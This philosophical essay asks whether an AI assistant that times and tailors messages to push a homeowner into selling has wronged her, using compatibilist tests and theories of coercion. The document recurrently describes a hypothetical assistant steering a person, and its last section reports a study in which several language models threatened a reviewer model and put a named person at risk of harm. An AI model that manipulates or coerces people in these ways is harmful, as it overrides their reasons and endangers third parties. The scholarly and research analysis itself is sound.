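Another objection draws on Byrnes's own earlier writing. He had said that if a decision can be predicted from the laws of physics, the prediction is that the person will think it over and then decide, so her thinking is part of what causes the result. A commenter remarked that this reinvents compatibilism, and Byrnes agreed that the idea was not new. It weakens his argument, because it suggests asking what a chain of causes passes through rather than where it begins. The chain leading to a sale passes through Mara's thinking if she sold because she read the report and weighed the repairs, but not if she sold out of panic.

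The third proposal compares outcomes across listeners. A commenter imagines an AI that tries to make everybody want pink ponies. It will adapt its arguments to each person, but we can predict where every conversation will end without knowing who is in it. The result of honest advice depends on the listener. This test works no matter how good the model is. The buyer's assistant tries to get every owner to sell, whereas with an honest adviser some would sell and some would stay. The test needs qualification, since a good mathematics teacher also wants the whole class to reach the same answer, and the commenter admits that intelligent people given enough helpful advice will sometimes converge.

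A reliable predictor can foresee the result of what it says and still have some other reason for saying it. An older, even simpler claim on such forums is that the predictor can't avoid manipulating people, because it knows what will follow from anything it says, or from saying nothing, and so picks the outcome whatever it does. But foreseeing a result is different from acting in order to get it. Suppose a surgeon knows that her patient will agree to an operation once he hears the survival rate. She tells him because he asked, and she would have told him even if she had expected him to refuse. The assistant sends Mara the report because the model predicts that it will produce a sale, and would have kept quiet if the model had predicted the opposite. Only the assistant is steering, although the surgeon may predict just as well.

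### Whether the influencer does wrong

The manipulation arguments are about whether Plum and Ernie are responsible. The buyer wants a conclusion about himself, namely that his assistant did nothing wrong. To get there he needs a further premise:

*An influencer wrongs someone only if the influence leaves her less free, or less responsible, than ordinary causes would have.*

Two more of De Marco and Cyr's cases show why this is hard to believe. While Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, is asleep, a team of psychologists replaces her values with those of a murderer. The next day she kills a neighbour. Natalie is just as kind until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way, and she too kills a neighbour. It is difficult to judge Natalie's responsibility differently from Sally's, since their minds changed in the same way. But only Sally was wronged. The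 state of the person influenced therefore doesn't determine whether an influencer has done wrong.

Hard-liners have no reason to accept the premise, and some of their own arguments go against it. They think the manipulated Plum is responsible, so they have to explain why he seems innocent. One of their explanations, as De Marco and Cyr report, is that we rightly blame the manipulator and then wrongly infer that his victim is blameless. That explanation makes sense only if both can be to blame at once. Fischer suggests that we are reacting to a loss of autonomy, which he thinks a person can suffer while remaining responsible. If so, the manipulator could have taken something important from Plum even if Plum deserves prison.

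Patrick Todd's work on the standing to blame leads to a similar point. Todd imagines that God creates a deterministic world, knowing that Ernie will kill a man called Jones in it, and then blames Ernie for the killing. This seems outrageous, and Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie is not blameworthy. Matt King objected that this explanation would apply equally to anyone who blamed Ernie, whereas God's blaming him seems especially wrong. Paul Russell had already argued that a victim of manipulation can be responsible even though the manipulator has no standing to blame him. If Russell is right, Mara may be answerable for having signed, but the buyer has no standing to blame her for it.

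Free-will sceptics such as Pereboom hold that nobody deserves blame, including the neuroscientists and the buyer. But even in Pereboom's own terms, deserving blame is different from doing wrong. On his definition, as McKenna reports it, a person is blameworthy if she acts freely and knows that her act is morally wrong. Freedom and wrongness are separate conditions here, so an act that isn't free can still be wrong. Pereboom also describes the ordinary determined act as immoral, even though its blameworthiness is in doubt. A more radical sceptic might say that nobody does wrong unless he could have done otherwise. The buyer could use that view to excuse the timing in the third row of Mara's table, but it would equally excuse the threat in the last row and Plum's murder of White.

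Mara's case and Plum's also raise different questions: whether Plum is to blame for killing someone, and whether Mara's signature on a contract gives the buyer a right to her flat. Suppose Mara had promised her sister never to sell. A hard-liner could blame her for breaking the promise on that anxious evening and still deny that the buyer may hold her to the sale, since a person can be to blame for a choice without being bound by it.

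The second half of the buyer's defence was that he took nothing from Mara if none of her choices were ever her own. But even if all her choices were caused, she could still lose her home, believe something false about it, or spend an evening more frightened than she needed to be. If the assistant lied to her about the repairs and she believed it, her belief would be false however well the assistant understood her, and a better model of her would make the lie more likely to work.

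## Compatibilist tests for telling a steered choice from a merely caused one

Compatibilists believe that some caused choices are a person's own and others are not, so they need a way to tell the two apart. Harry Frankfurt looks at whether the person approves of the desire that moved her, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza at whether her way of deciding responds to reasons, and Alfred Mele at how she came to have her values. They designed these tests to decide who is responsible for what, and their hard cases involve brainwashers and brain surgeons rather than an assistant that times a message well. In 2017, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias proposed a different kind of test, which compares how well the influencer's decisions and the person's own explain what she did.

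### Approving of one's own desires

People have desires about their desires. A smoker, for example, can want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Under Frankfurt's 1971 test, a person acts of her own free will if she wants to be moved by the desire that moved her. Philosophers call this approval higher-order endorsement. Frankfurt's best-known examples are two addicts who both take a drug because they crave it. One hates his craving and fights it, so when he takes the drug anyway, he does not act of his own free will. The other is glad of his craving and would want it back if it faded, so he takes the drug of his own free will even though he couldn't have resisted the craving.

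Suppose Mara sold because she dreads large bills. She passes if she thinks of this dread as good sense that has kept her out of debt, and fails if she is ashamed of it and has spent years trying to be calmer about money. The assistant doesn't affect either result, which would be the same if the report had happened to arrive by post that evening.

A good predictor can also make sure that Mara passes the test. The assistant could search her motives for one she is proud of, such as wanting to help her sister with money, and appeal to it. She would then sell because of a desire she fully endorses, but which the assistant picked because it would work. Frankfurt would probably accept that she passes, since he thought people can be responsible even for actions that come from a character someone else gave them.

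Gary Watson raised a more general doubt. A desire about a desire is still only a desire, and it isn't clear why it should represent what Mara really wants when her other desires don't. It may also change quickly. Mara might approve of her caution one evening and consider it panic the next morning. Frankfurt later required the approval to be wholehearted, which would probably rule out approval that lasted only one evening.

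### Responding to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 test concerns the process that produced the choice. Applying it means keeping that process the same, changing the person's reasons, and working out what she would then do. She must recognise good reasons in a pattern that makes sense. Someone who could see that a job abroad was a reason to sell her flat, but couldn't see that a better job abroad was one too, would fail. The person must also be able to act on at least one good reason to choose differently, though she may ignore many others. Fischer and Ravizza call a process that meets both requirements moderately reasons-responsive.

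Mara easily meets Fischer and Ravizza's conditions. Even on her anxious evening, she would have refused to sell if the buyer had halved his offer or if she had learned that insurance would cover the repairs. She would probably meet them even if the assistant had threatened her, since she might still have defied the threat for a good enough reason, such as saving her sister's life. The conditions are easy to meet because Fischer and Ravizza want to identify people who can answer for what they do. A person under threat usually can, but that doesn't establish that her signature binds her.

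The process must also be the person's own. She makes it her own, usually while growing up, by coming to see that her choices affect the world and that others may fairly hold her accountable for them. According to Pereboom, Fischer uses this requirement to explain why Professor Plum is not responsible when neuroscientists intervene directly in his brain. The process is not Plum's own because he never accepted remote stimulation as a way of making up his mind.

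Mara has made decisions while worried all her adult life, so "deciding while worried" is a process she owns. She has never accepted "deciding at an hour that a machine picked because she would be worried." Both phrases describe what happened, and Fischer and Ravizza offer no general rule for choosing between them.

A person who responds to reasons can still be steered by a predictor, and may even be easier to steer. If true facts reliably sway Mara, an assistant that knows which ones sway her can send those that favour a sale and leave out the rest, and her thinking will still pass the reasons-responsiveness test at every step.

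### Where the values came from

Two people can have the same desires today even if one developed her values over time and the other received them overnight. Sally, the kind woman whom psychologists gave a murderer's values while she slept, may approve of her new desires and respond to reasons as well as any lifelong murderer does. Mele concludes that autonomy also depends on how a person acquired her values. On his account, she is not autonomous with respect to a value if she acquired it in a way that bypassed her ability to control her mental life and she cannot now get rid of it, unless she arranged this herself.

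To apply the test to Mara, we list the values behind the sale and trace each one to its origin. She wanted a quiet home and no debts long before the assistant knew anything about her, so she passes, and the anxious evening doesn't affect the result. A historical condition is more likely to matter when somebody influences a person for months.

Even then, the test picks out people with a bad history rather than people whom somebody steered. Natalie, whose values changed in an electromagnetic storm, fails for the same reason as Sally. Ernie passes even though the goddess Diana designed him as a fertilised egg, because he had no earlier self for anyone to bypass. Mele intended Ernie to pass. Torek's *How Manipulation Arguments Mischaracterize Determinism* quotes Mele's stipulation that Ernie has no relevant "compelled or coercively produced attitudes" and meets a version of Mele's own conditions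 for acting freely.

### The causal-source test

Frankfurt, Fischer and Mele examine only Mara, while Deery and Nahmias also examine the assistant, using the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* begins with the common-sense idea behind such accounts, that a causal relationship is one people could exploit to control things. On Woodward's account, X causes Y if changing X from outside, while leaving other things as they are, would change Y. Pearl writes this kind of outside change as "do".

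By that standard the sale has many causes, including the report, the hour, Mara's savings and her own decision. Deery and Nahmias rank causes by how well each keeps predicting the result when things change. Tierney and Glick, in *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, separate two parts of this ranking. A cause is more *reliable* the more widely it can vary, in the same circumstances, and still predict the result. It is more *stable* the more widely the circumstances can vary while it still predicts the result. The causal source of an act is the cause that ranks highest. Deery and Nahmias propose that a person can be fully free and responsible only if her own decision-making is the causal source of what she does.

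The main test is whether the outcome stays stable when circumstances change. William James contrasted Romeo with iron filings drawn to a magnet. A card placed in between stops the filings, whereas Romeo finds a way round a wall to reach Juliet. People who want something adjust their means to the obstacles, so what they want predicts the result in many circumstances. Byrnes's description of wanting rests on the same observation.

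Torek illustrates the test with two men who each steal a wallet: Ernie, whose theft Diana planned, and an ordinary man called Bernie. If Bernie's sister had phoned with exciting news, the call would have distracted him from the wallet. A call from Ernie's sister would not have stopped him, because Diana would have foreseen it and made sure that his phone was off. Diana's plan predicts Ernie's theft across more circumstances than his own decision-making does, so she is the causal source. Nobody is in that position with Bernie. The distant past helped to cause his theft too, but nothing in it would have kept the call from distracting him.

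The test needs one change to fit Mara's case. Deery and Nahmias look at the link between a decision and the act that follows it, but the assistant interferes earlier, between Mara's reasons and her decision. Suppose there are 100 versions of her situation. The offer and the cost of repairs vary, and in some versions she has a new job in another town or a sister nearby. Once she knows about the repairs, her reasons favour selling in 45 versions and keeping the flat in 55.

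The assistant could send every owner the same report at the same hour, whatever its client hopes for. Or it could consult its model each time and choose the message and the hour that give the highest chance of a sale (leaving threats aside). The numbers are invented:

| | Same report every time | Message adapted each time |
|---|---|---|
| Sales in the 45 versions where her reasons favour selling | 42 | 45 |
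| Sales in the 55 versions where her reasons favour keeping | 3 | 50 |
| All sales | 45 | 95 |
| "She does what her reasons favour" is right in | 94 | 50 |
| "She does what the buyer wants" is right in | 45 | 95 |

With the fixed report, anyone who knew Mara's reasons could predict her decision 94 times out of 100 (42 sales and 52 refusals). Predictions based on what the buyer wanted would be slightly less accurate than a coin toss. With the adapted messages, predictions based on her reasons are no better than a coin toss, while those based on the buyer's goal are right 95 times out of 100, so the goal is now the source of the sale.

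One can check this by changing the assistant's goal. Suppose Mara's sister hired it to keep Mara in the flat. If it adapted its messages just as well to that goal, Mara would stay in about 95 versions instead of selling in 95. With the fixed report, Mara's decisions would not change.

The difference lies in what the assistant would have sent in other circumstances, so the messages it actually sent don't always show it. Marius Usher objected that Diana can do nothing more once Ernie exists, so she cannot ensure the theft if, for example, it rains that day. Tierney and Glick reply that if it had been going to rain, Diana would have planned differently from the start. Similarly, even if Mara receives the same report as every other owner, the assistant is still steering her if it would have sent something else had her reasons been different.

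In *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, Deery and Nahmias use a row of dominoes to explain why nobody could predict as perfectly as Diana does. The 5,000 dominoes take 500 seconds to fall and then switch on a sign. A solar flare leaves the sun as the first domino falls, and its radiation arrives just in time to disable the switch. No information travels faster than light, so nobody on earth could have known about the flare when pushing the first domino.

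Anyone who acts once and waits 30 years faces the same limit. It constrains the buyer's assistant much less, because the assistant can read Mara's reply and try again. Torek notes that a goddess who kept stepping in like that would be a more reliable and more stable cause of the theft than Ernie.

### Objections to the causal-source test

The more reliable cause of an outcome and the more stable one can be different people's decisions. In Tierney and Glick's example, a mafia boss hires an assassin, who poisons the victim's dinner on a Thursday. The assassin's decision is the more reliable cause, because she could have chosen many other methods and days and the victim would still have died, whereas the boss could choose only whether to hire somebody and whom. But the boss's decision is more stable. If the assassin had been killing for fun, a cold or a good film on television might have stopped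 her. Under the boss's orders she would carry on despite such things, and if she failed he could hire someone else.

Deery and Nahmias don't explain how to weigh the two, and Tierney and Glick think every way of doing so goes wrong:

- If the source must come first on both counts, the murder has no source and neither of them is responsible.
- If coming first on either count is enough, both are responsible, but then Ernie can be too, because his decision predicts the theft as reliably as Diana's.
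- If stability decides, the assassin is not responsible. Neither is a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole, if the pothole would have caused a crash in more circumstances than his distraction would.
- If being a source is a matter of degree, Ernie is a source to exactly the same degree as Bernie, since each man's decision is related to his theft in the same way.

This is a strong argument against using the test to excuse people, but a weaker one against the comparison in Mara's table. That comparison shows how much the assistant controlled the outcome and leaves open whether Mara is also responsible for it.

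Torek also objects to looking for a single source. He and Tierney and Glick point out that when several people pursue a goal together, each is usually responsible, and one person's share doesn't reduce another's. Torek emphasises instead that Diana's control over the theft doesn't depend on how Ernie deliberates. If Ernie had thought about it differently, she would have used another of his motives. Torek calls this usurping his control. The phrase suits the adapted messages, because whatever reason Mara finds for staying, the assistant looks for something that outweighs it.

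Torek thinks the ordinary past never takes away anyone's control. If our best physical theories are deterministic, they work in both directions, so the complete present fixes the past just as the past fixes the present. If someone had decided differently, the microscopic state of the world 30 years earlier would have been different too. In Torek's example, Alice stirs the air as she leaves for work, and two weeks later this causes a particular snowflake to blow off an Antarctic ice shelf. She has no control over the snowflake, but nobody would infer that she had no control over when she left. Torek thinks we make the same mistake in reverse if we infer that she lacked control because her action had causes in a past she didn't control.

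Many readers will find it hard to believe that the past depends on Bernie in any sense, although Torek doesn't claim that Bernie causes it. The contrast with the assistant doesn't depend on the physics. Mara's bank balance also affects her decision, but unlike the assistant, it doesn't change in response when she thinks of a reason to stay.

Pereboom's machine, which nobody designed, is another difficulty. It doesn't adjust to circumstances, so it isn't the source of what Plum does. Tierney and Glick report that Deery and Nahmias accept that a victim can be responsible when the manipulator is not the source. The same would apply to Natalie after the storm, which many people won't believe. But as a test of whether somebody steered her, the source test gives the correct answer, since nobody did.

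The test also doesn't show whether the steering was wrong. The mathematics teacher who wants her whole class to reach the same answer would have numbers much like the assistant's. The result also depends on which reasons count as Mara's. A threat gives her a very good reason to sell. If that reason counts, "she does what her reasons favour" will be right nearly every time she gives in to a threat, and she will look as free as she did with the fixed report. Before applying the test, somebody has to decide whether reasons that the assistant created to steer her count as hers.

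### Experiments on prediction and manipulation

Several psychologists and philosophers have studied whether people without philosophical training make a similar distinction. Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, gave people stories about a future technology that predicts every decision perfectly from earlier brain activity. In one experiment, the story stressed that the mind is physical; in another, mind-readers made the predictions. Each time, most people thought the person in the story still had free will, unless the story also raised the possibility of manipulation.

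*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, by Nahmias and Thompson, reports how 122 students responded to a story about a woman named Jill. She wears a scanner in a light cap for a month, and neuroscientists know how she will vote before she does. They can predict her choices even when she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they cannot alter what she does. Of the students, 91% agreed that she voted for governor of her own free will, and 90% agreed that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

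In another version, with 166 participants, the neuroscientists could also change Jill's decisions without her noticing. When they changed a decision, 80% of participants said she lacked free will. When they could have changed a decision but left it alone, 74% said she had made it freely, compared with 91% when they could only predict her decisions.

Nahmias and Thompson's explanation is that people excuse someone when they think her reasons played no part in causing what she did. Only 21% thought this about Jill when the neuroscientists just predicted her choices, but 59% did when the neuroscientists changed her choices. Neither version of the story tests a case like the buyer's assistant, which uses its predictions to change what Mara does, but only by sending messages that work through her thoughts and feelings.

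Participants may not have accepted that the predictions were perfect. In *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017) gave the stories about Jill, unchanged, to 102 people. Of those who read the prediction story, 94% said that she chose freely. But 69% of this group also said that she could have voted for another candidate after the brain activity that predicted her vote had occurred, and 84% said that she could have changed her mind once she became aware of her choice. Rose and colleagues argue that neither is possible if the predictions are perfect, and conclude that people had replaced the story in their minds with one in which nothing determines Jill's choice.

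This weakens the evidence that people are comfortable with perfect prediction, but perhaps not by much. "She could have changed her mind" may mean only that she would have done so if she had wanted to, which many compatibilists accept. Rose and colleagues partly avoided this ambiguity in their last experiment by asking people to imagine rolling time back and letting events unfold again. People again assumed that the choice was undetermined. The dispute matters less for a predictor like the assistant, because its forecasts are only probabilities and Mara may not do what it predicts.

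Other experiments are about the manipulator's intentions. In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw used stories in which someone does something immoral under constraints created by a third party. People blamed him less if the third party had intended him to do it, but only when his act matched that intention precisely, apparently because they then saw the third party as controlling him. Deery and Nahmias cite this work, and similar experiments by Dylan Murray and Tania Lombrozo, as evidence for their test. In these studies, people regard a manipulator as the cause of an act when she meant to bring it about, and less so, or not at all, when she brought it about unintentionally.

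The results fit the causal-source test, but they fit a simpler explanation just as well. Someone who intends a result will usually adjust to obstacles, so people may be reacting to the intention itself rather than to the stability that comes with it. An AI system that adapts its messages very effectively could produce the same stability without having anything most people would call an intention.

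Answers to such questions also shift with the wording. Knobe and Nichols, in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, describe an experiment about a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. When asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 14% said yes. When asked about a man there who burns down his house to kill his wife and three children, 72% said he was fully responsible.

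Nahmias's *Is Free Will an Illusion?* reports a pilot study of 152 people that described the same imaginary brain-scanning experiment under two different headlines, each with matching comments from the scientist. When the headline called free will an illusion, 63% thought the experiment was evidence against free will, compared with 16% when the headline announced a discovery about how free will works.

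Surveys of this kind are good evidence about what people mean by "free will", and they count against the claim by some scientists that accurate brain-based prediction would refute free will as most people understand it. They can't establish that the ordinary understanding is correct. They are also weak support for any test that depends on a fine distinction, since a headline can move the answers by 47 percentage points. Participants answered questions about free will, responsibility and blame, not about whether a buyer may enforce a contract that his assistant steered Jill into signing.

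## Coercion as a threat measured against a baseline

Since a person under threat can still respond to reasons, theories of coercion focus on how the threat changed her options. Most of them build on a 1969 article by Robert Nozick, who described a threat as making refusal worse than it would be in the normal course of events. Philosophers have argued ever since about what "normal" means.

### Nozick's conditions

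Suppose the buyer owns the flat above Mara's, and his assistant tells her that unless she sells, he will let his bath overflow until her ceiling comes down. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on coercion, Nozick's view is that the buyer coerces Mara if and only if:

1. he aims to keep her from doing something (here, from keeping her flat);
2. he communicates a claim to her, in this case through the assistant;
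3. the claim indicates that if she keeps the flat, he will bring about a consequence that makes keeping it less desirable to her than giving it up;
4. she finds the claim credible;
5. she does not keep the flat;
6. part of her reason for giving it up is to make the flood less likely.

The sixth condition excludes anyone who ignored the threat and would have sold anyway. The fifth means that a failed threat coerces nobody. Most philosophers who discuss the point agree with Nozick, but the result is odd here. If the assistant sends the same threat to 100 people like Mara and five of them refuse, it has coerced at most 95, although it treated all 100 alike. According to the encyclopedia entry, whether someone gives in may depend only on their mood at the time. Grant Lamond and others suggest keeping "coercion" for attempts that succeed and calling an attempt "coercive" whether or not it succeeds.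 This seems sensible, because whether Mara's signature binds her and whether the buyer behaved badly are separate questions.

### Robbers, merchants and rescuers

The third condition also fits ordinary trade. Scott Anderson, the philosopher who wrote the encyclopedia entry, imagines setting a high price for his first edition of *On Liberty* when somebody badly wants it. Anderson (2008) points out in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* that one could describe this as demanding money and threatening to withhold the book. A robber and a bookseller both propose to do one thing if the other person pays and something less welcome if she doesn't.

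Nozick separates threats from offers with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". We compare this baseline with the outcome the person likes less, which is usually what happens if she refuses. If refusing leaves her worse off than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. The robber is threatening a passer-by because she would normally keep her purse without being hurt. The bookseller is only making her an offer, since if she refuses to pay she goes without the book, as she normally would.

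"Expected" can mean what we predict people will do or what we think they ought to do. Harry Frankfurt later suggested a third baseline, which is what would happen without the proposer's contribution. The table applies all three baselines to four proposals. The numbers are invented and show how good each outcome is for the recipient, with 0 for an ordinary day.

| Proposal | If she agrees | If she refuses | Predicted baseline | Moral baseline | Subtraction baseline |
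|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber demands her money or her life | −5 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A merchant raises the price of a book worth 5 to her from 2 to 3 | +2 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 0 |
| A rescuer demands her savings to pull her out of the water | −50 | −100 | 0 | 0 or −100 | −100 |
| A slave owner will skip tomorrow's beating if she does a task | −5 | −30 | −30 | 0 | 0 |

A proposal counts as a threat if refusing it would leave the person worse off than the baseline. The robber's proposal is a threat on all three baselines, but for everyone else's proposals, the result depends on which baseline is used.

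The **predicted baseline** is what would probably have happened without the proposal. It has the advantage of being factual, but Nozick's slave case shows a problem with it. An owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says he will not do so tomorrow if and only if the slave does a certain task. The slave expected a beating anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off than he expected, and the proposal counts as an offer. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Under this baseline, someone can turn his threats into offers by mistreating people regularly enough.

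**The moral baseline.** The slave faces a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him, because nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick held that when the predicted and moral baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers, and the slave prefers the moral one. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the baselines differ, and proposed letting them decide every case. But workers would prefer to be paid without working, so on Gorr's proposal an employer who warns that he will dismiss people for shirking seems to be coercing them.

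The moral baseline is hard to apply to the rescuer, because people disagree about what strangers owe each other. Throwing somebody overboard violates her rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* ask whether refusing somebody an easy and safe rescue also violates her rights. If it doesn't, the rescuer can demand an exorbitant fee without threatening or coercing the drowning woman, though he may still be exploiting her. The table therefore gives two figures for him.

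**The subtraction baseline.** Frankfurt's objection to Nozick concerned a merchant who raises his prices. A 2026 ethics handout on Frankfurt's theory explains that the customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making a poorer offer. Frankfurt's remedy is, roughly, to subtract what the proposer would do and compare the result with what happens if the person refuses. Without the merchant, the customer would have no book, and she also gets none if she refuses to pay, so he is making an offer. The slave would have a better morning without the owner's beating, so the owner is making a threat. Both answers seem right, and reaching them required no moral judgement.

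Subtracting the person who makes the proposal gives worse answers when we depend on that person. Suppose a nurse tells a diabetic patient that she will withhold his insulin unless he leaves her his house. Without the nurse he would have no insulin, so under this test her proposal counts as an offer. To call it a threat, we have to say that she owes him the insulin, which relies on the moral baseline again.

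### Wertheimer's test and the charge of circularity

Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) is the most influential defence of the moral baseline. He worked out his view by studying how American courts treat contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to medical procedures. On his test, a proposal is coercive if it is wrongful and the person has no acceptable alternative to giving in. It is wrongful if refusing would leave her worse off than she ought to be, which often means that the proposer would violate her rights.

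The second part depends on what the proposer demands as well as on what he threatens. A threat to break a window doesn't excuse a killing, but in an example from Kiener, a threat to cut off someone's arm might well entitle the threatened person to damage a car. In Mara's case, the buyer's proposal is clearly wrongful because a flood would violate her rights, but it is less clear whether she has an acceptable alternative. If the police would stop the buyer or a court would quickly make him pay for the ceiling, she may be expected to refuse and rely on them.

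Critics object that a test like this is circular. We ask whether the buyer coerced Mara partly because we want to know whether he wronged her. If we have to decide that his proposal was wrongful before we can call it coercive, then calling it coercive doesn't help us decide whether he wronged her.

Wertheimer's defenders can reply that the threatened act is wrong for some reason other than coercion. We know without a theory of coercion that flooding a neighbour's flat is wrong, whether or not anybody threatens to do it. The theory takes that wrong as given and uses it to explain a different moral fact, that Mara's signature doesn't bind her. But as the encyclopedia entry notes, a moralized theory relies heavily on a background theory of rights and duties, so people who disagree about those will disagree about coercion too.

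The charge of circularity is harder to answer in cases of blackmail. In another of Kiener's examples, someone threatens to report a person's crimes unless that person enrols in a clinical trial. Reporting crimes is legitimate, so the threatened act isn't wrong in itself. Some moralized accounts say that the blackmailer puts undue pressure on his victim by improperly linking the threatened report to his demand. But "undue pressure" is nearly another name for coercion, so this explanation looks circular.

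Moralized accounts also have difficulty with justified coercion. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing the gunman, even though he is acting legitimately. William Edmundson argues instead that enforcing just laws isn't coercive on a moralized account, because if the state is right to punish criminals, its threat of punishment doesn't make them worse off than they ought to be. Wertheimer and others avoid this result by counting threats as coercive if they would be wrong without a special justification. Jailing people is normally wrong, so threatening to jail them can be coercive even when a good reason makes it permissible.

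The best argument for a moral baseline is that we seem to need one to judge whether consent is valid. "Sleep with me or I will fire you" invalidates consent, whereas "do your job or I will fire you" does not, although both threaten the same loss. Kiener reports that philosophers who define coercion without moral terms often admit that they can't directly explain when it invalidates consent. Deciding whether Mara's contract is valid will probably require a moral judgement at some point, but classifying what the buyer did to her may not.

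### Coercion as the power to enforce

Anderson's own account does not use a baseline. He thinks Nozick and his successors focused on how a threat looks to its victim and neglected what enables someone to make one. A man with a gun and a child with an obvious water pistol can both make a demand, intend it to work and believe it will. Both may therefore meet all of Nozick's requirements for the coercer, even though only the man can coerce anyone.

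*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson 2010) describes coercion as the use of a power to decide what another person will or won't do. The clearest examples of such power are the powers to kill, injure and lock up, which can prevent nearly everything a person might want to do. On this approach, someone with that power can force another person to meet his demand before she can do anything else she wants. He can also use the power directly, without a threat, so handcuffs are as coercive as threats. To be coercing her, he must also have created the imbalance of power or be exploiting one that isn't her fault. A rescuer who finds a man in a deep hole and charges him for a rope may be exploiting him. If the rescuer dug the hole and pushed the man in, he is coercing him.

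In Anderson's example, Smith demands $50 from Jones and says he will otherwise smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer. Nozick would ask whether Jones believes him. Anderson also asks whether Jones could put the car in a garage, what Smith would gain by smashing it after Jones has refused, and whether Jones could take revenge or rely on the police. If Jones has an easy defence and pays anyway, Anderson doubts that Smith coerced him. Mara's case raises similar questions, such as whether she can have the water to the upstairs flat cut off.

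Bluffs look like a counterexample, since a robber with a realistic imitation gun has no power to shoot. Anderson replies that the bluffer takes advantage of other robbers' past behavior. People believe the bluffer because robbers with real guns have shot those who refused, and the bluff would stop working if too many robbers carried imitations.

Anderson accepts that his account is narrower than everyday usage. The owners of a rabbit named Toby once announced online that they would cook him unless people paid them $50,000. Anderson denies that they coerced anyone who paid, because those people acted out of affection and had no obligation to save the rabbit. He would count a threat to kidnap someone's child as coercion, since parents are obliged to protect their children. The account may therefore miss some threats made by predictive systems. A system that can predict exactly what a particular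 person can't bear to lose could make very effective threats like the one against Toby, without having power over the rest of her life.

### When compliance is certain

None of the baseline accounts requires the victim to be unpredictable. Let *r* be the value of what happens to her if she refuses and *b* the value of the baseline. The proposal is a threat if *r* < *b*, and this condition does not depend on the probability that she will refuse. In the robbery, *r* = −100 and *b* = 0, so the proposal is a threat whether the victim has a 50% chance of handing over the money or is certain to. If she is certain to, nobody will see what would have happened if she had refused, but she would still have suffered for it.

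Nozick's other conditions don't depend on unpredictability either. His full version requires the coercer to believe that the threat will change how the victim sees her options, and an accurate model gives the buyer excellent grounds to believe this. Mara must also sell partly to avoid the flood, and that is still her reason even if someone knows in advance that she will act on it.

The predicted baseline depends on a forecast of how other people will treat a person, not of what that person will choose. It gives the wrong result in the slave case because the owner's cruelty is predictable. An agent that can change what people expect can therefore also change this baseline.

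Wertheimer's second requirement concerns whether the victim is entitled to give in, not whether she will. Joel Feinberg's account instead measures coercion by the pressure the victim feels, which implies that someone with a terrible fear of being patted on the back can be coerced by the threat of a pat. The encyclopedia entry treats this implication as a problem for Feinberg. The problem is less serious if a predictor can find such fears and use them, because the threat of a pat may then be as effective as the threat of a gun.

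Frankfurt comes closest to making certainty part of coercion. He held that a coercive threat arouses a desire so powerful that it will move the victim whether or not she wants to act on it or thinks it reasonable. If that were enough for coercion, some irresistible offers would be coercive too. But being able to predict an act with certainty doesn't show that the desire behind it was irresistible. We can be sure that a sensible woman will give a gunman her purse, since doing so is plainly reasonable, and she may do it calmly.

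On the enforcement approach, coercion depends on whether the coercer can get his way even if the victim resists. The encyclopedia entry gives the example of a bouncer who can carry a customer out of a bar whether she likes it or not. If she walks out when he threatens to do so, her leaving is hardly more voluntary than being carried. The assistant's 95% is different, because the buyer can flood Mara's flat but cannot own it unless she decides to sign.

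Gideon Yaffe thinks that threats undermine freedom because "coercers don't merely produce, but also track, the compliance of their victims". Within limits, if one threat would fail, the coercer picks another that would work. This resembles the causal-source test, in which an influencer has more control the more reliably it adapts. If Yaffe is right, a coercer with a better model of his victim is a greater danger to her freedom.

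Better models may also lead to more threats, because they can identify people who are likely to give in. Suppose the buyer gains 10 if a threat succeeds and loses 40 if the owner refuses, because he always carries out his threats. Half of all owners give in 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. If he can't tell them apart, a threat succeeds half the time and has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 40 = −15, so he makes none. If his assistant can identify the owners who usually give in, a threat to one of them has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40 = 7.5, so he threatens them.

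### What AI systems do with threats

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, measured how well AI systems coerce each other. One language model sought approval for a proposal, and another had to check it against a written policy and approve or reject it. The proposals were a plan that raised data-protection problems, computer code with a security flaw and a report that departed from its pre-registered method, so the reviewer had grounds to reject each one. The researchers told the first model to persuade, deceive or coerce the reviewer, and compared the results with runs without this instruction. For coercion, they gave the first model tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or put a named person at risk of reputational or financial harm. The reviewer received automatic alerts when the first model used these tools.

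| Instruction | Rise in approvals, all runs (percentage points) | Rise in runs where the model tried and obeyed the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Deceive | 31.2 | 35.5 |
| Persuade | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| Coerce | 5.7 | 15.0 |

The two columns differ most for coercion, partly because some models refused to coerce. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in 95% of its runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats in nearly every run, and in 64% to 91% of runs they used a tool that put the named person at greater risk. The 15-point figure is probably too high, because the runs in that column are a selected group. An estimate that avoids this selection is about 10 points, or about 6 after a further correction.

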